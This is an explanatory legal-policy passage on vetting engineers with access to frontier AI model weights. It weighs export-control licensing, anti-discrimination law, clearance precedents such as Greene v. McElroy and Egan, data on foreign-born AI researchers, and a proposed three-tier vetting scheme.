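| Engineer | Lab's own policy | Commerce requires a license for foreign persons | Congress limits access to US citizens |
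|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese national on a work visa | Some risk | Lab must deny access until it gets a license | Lab must deny access |
| Refugee | High risk if it costs the engineer the job | No license needed, so the risk remains | Lab must deny access |
| Dual citizen | High risk | No license needed, so the risk remains | Engineer may have access |

The Chinese engineer cannot use section 1324b's citizenship rule. But if the lab gives a French engineer on the same visa access to the weights, the Chinese engineer could argue that the real reason for denying him or her access is national origin. 42 U.S.C. 1981, a Reconstruction-era civil rights law, may also help because it gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. In *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998), the Second Circuit read that law to forbid private discrimination against noncitizens, though the Fifth Circuit had taken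 the opposite view.

If Commerce did require a license, the lab would have a clear reason to keep the Chinese engineer away from the weights, because showing them to the engineer would be a deemed export. The lab would need to file a separate application for each foreign employee and include a resume, which officials would check for the risk of diversion. Under the H-1B rules, the lab would generally have to keep paying an engineer who had no work to do while the application was pending.

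The refugee is in the same legal position as the people SpaceX allegedly turned away. Section 1324b bans discrimination in hiring, recruiting and firing. It mentions assignments only among the restrictions a judge can lift after finding a violation, so the lab might be able to keep the refugee on staff and deny access to one file. But for a researcher whose job is to run experiments on the model, losing access may amount to losing the job. If the lab's real worry is the refugee's connection to Iran, Title VII applies as well.

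The dual citizen is a US citizen under both laws. The law firm Clifford Chance, which had also misread export rules, paid $132,000 in 2018 to settle a Justice Department case over a document-review project it had closed to noncitizens and dual citizens. Even the government's clearance guidelines do not treat a second citizenship as disqualifying by itself.

A citizens-only statute would probably survive a constitutional challenge, because courts give Congress wide latitude over noncitizens. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a federal agency's rule that barred most noncitizens from civil service jobs. But it left open whether the president or Congress could impose such a ban, and President Ford imposed one by executive order three months later. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law that excluded American citizens because of their Chinese or Russian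 ancestry.

### Clearance decisions and the right to answer them

William Greene was an engineer and the general manager of a company that made flight simulators for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy secretary withdrew his access to classified information over alleged ties to Communists, relying partly on informants whose names Greene never learned. He lost his job and later found work as a draftsman at about a quarter of his former pay.

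In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Greene. It found that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized the Defense Department to deprive people of their livelihoods without letting them confront the witnesses against them. The Court did not decide whether doing so would be constitutional with clear authorization. The following year, President Eisenhower gave contractors' employees a right to written reasons, a hearing and some cross-examination.

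A president who told agencies to vet AI engineers without specifying a fair procedure could run into the same problem. The engineers might have a stronger argument than Greene did, because they would lose access to their employer's secrets rather than the government's.

When officials do follow the rules, employees have little chance of overturning a clearance denial. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base in Washington State after the Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of past convictions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that the federal employees' appeals board could not review the Navy's judgment about him. The board could check only whether he had been denied a clearance that his job required and whether the Navy had followed its procedures. Appeals courts have since relied on *Egan* to reject many discrimination claims over clearances.

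The Court based *Egan* on the president's authority over national security information, so it is a weaker precedent for model weights that a company made with its own money. A judge might therefore look more closely at why officials rejected an engineer. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by providing for an independent review, as nuclear plants must do for workers they turn away.

### Checks on people who see nothing classified

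Under current rules, officials cannot issue clearances to everyone who handles commercial model weights. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves clearances for people with a foreseeable need for classified information. Agencies may not grant one just to let someone into a controlled area if they can reasonably keep that person away from classified material. A president could amend the order, but a private engineer could still refuse the background investigation.

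The government also runs background checks on people who need no classified access. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld checks on contract employees at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, including open-ended questions to their references. But those employees worked at a government facility under a government contract. To check engineers at a purely commercial developer, the government would need either each engineer's consent or a statute making the check a condition of access.

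The Trump administration has started with willing companies. NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum, lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways agencies may help developers secure their best models. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation on access, which would reduce the conflict with California's disclosure rules. It also proposes that Congress override those rules for defined sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for everyone else.

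A voluntary recommendation has two weaknesses. An engineer could lose a job over evidence that neither the engineer nor the employer had seen, which is close to what happened to Greene. And the developer might not be able to use Title VII's national security exception, because it would be following a recommendation rather than enforcing a requirement. Legislation could solve both problems by making the check compulsory and giving the engineer a way to contest the result.

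### Foreign staff at American developers

Frontier developers do not publish figures on their employees' nationality. The best available estimate covers the wider field. About 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to a finding by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security. Many may since have become citizens or permanent residents, so 70 percent overstates how many would need an export license. Immigrants also founded or cofounded 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes's 2025 list of top AI startups, according to the Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025).

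*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those then working at US institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. The sample included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions. In late 2025, 87 of them were still at US institutions and 10 had left for Chinese ones. The sample includes university researchers, so it does not show what share of frontier developers' staff is Chinese.

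Supporters of tighter limits argue that someone inside the company can get past defenses that would stop a hacker. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists personnel security among the main needs of a national program to protect AI systems. Foreign governments can also pressure citizens who have family at home, even those loyal to their employer. According to press reports cited by Just Security, administration officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected.

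The debate revived in October 2026, when the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of planting a recording device at the company's headquarters. Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes him as a Saudi national with a green card who had lived in the United States for more than a decade. Because of the green card, export rules would not have restricted his access. A citizens-only rule would have, but it would also have excluded every other permanent resident at the company.

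Opponents reply that researchers who leave may strengthen a competitor. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the company's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. One founder's career proves little about policy, and Sheehan and Zhuang stress that reasons for returning are often personal. But they see signs that fewer top researchers are coming from China, and that trend would be harder to reverse.

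Suspicion can drive people away without a formal ban. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, wrote that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. The United States did not lose him, because Google is also American, but a nationwide restriction would leave researchers like him no American alternative.

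Much of this trade-off depends on how many jobs a rule covers. Just Security proposes three levels of vetting:

- For most staff, the developer would check immigration status and government watchlists.
- For people who query unreleased models or test them for weapons and hacking abilities, it would also review foreign contacts.
- For the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards, it would use a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, based on the government's clearance guidelines.

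This would put the most intrusive checks where theft is easiest and judge people mainly by their contacts and conduct. Nationality would still play some part, because a test designed to draw weapons information out of a model could produce data covered by arms-export rules. The government's policy under those rules is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, and Just Security accepts that developers would probably have to keep them out of some of these tests.
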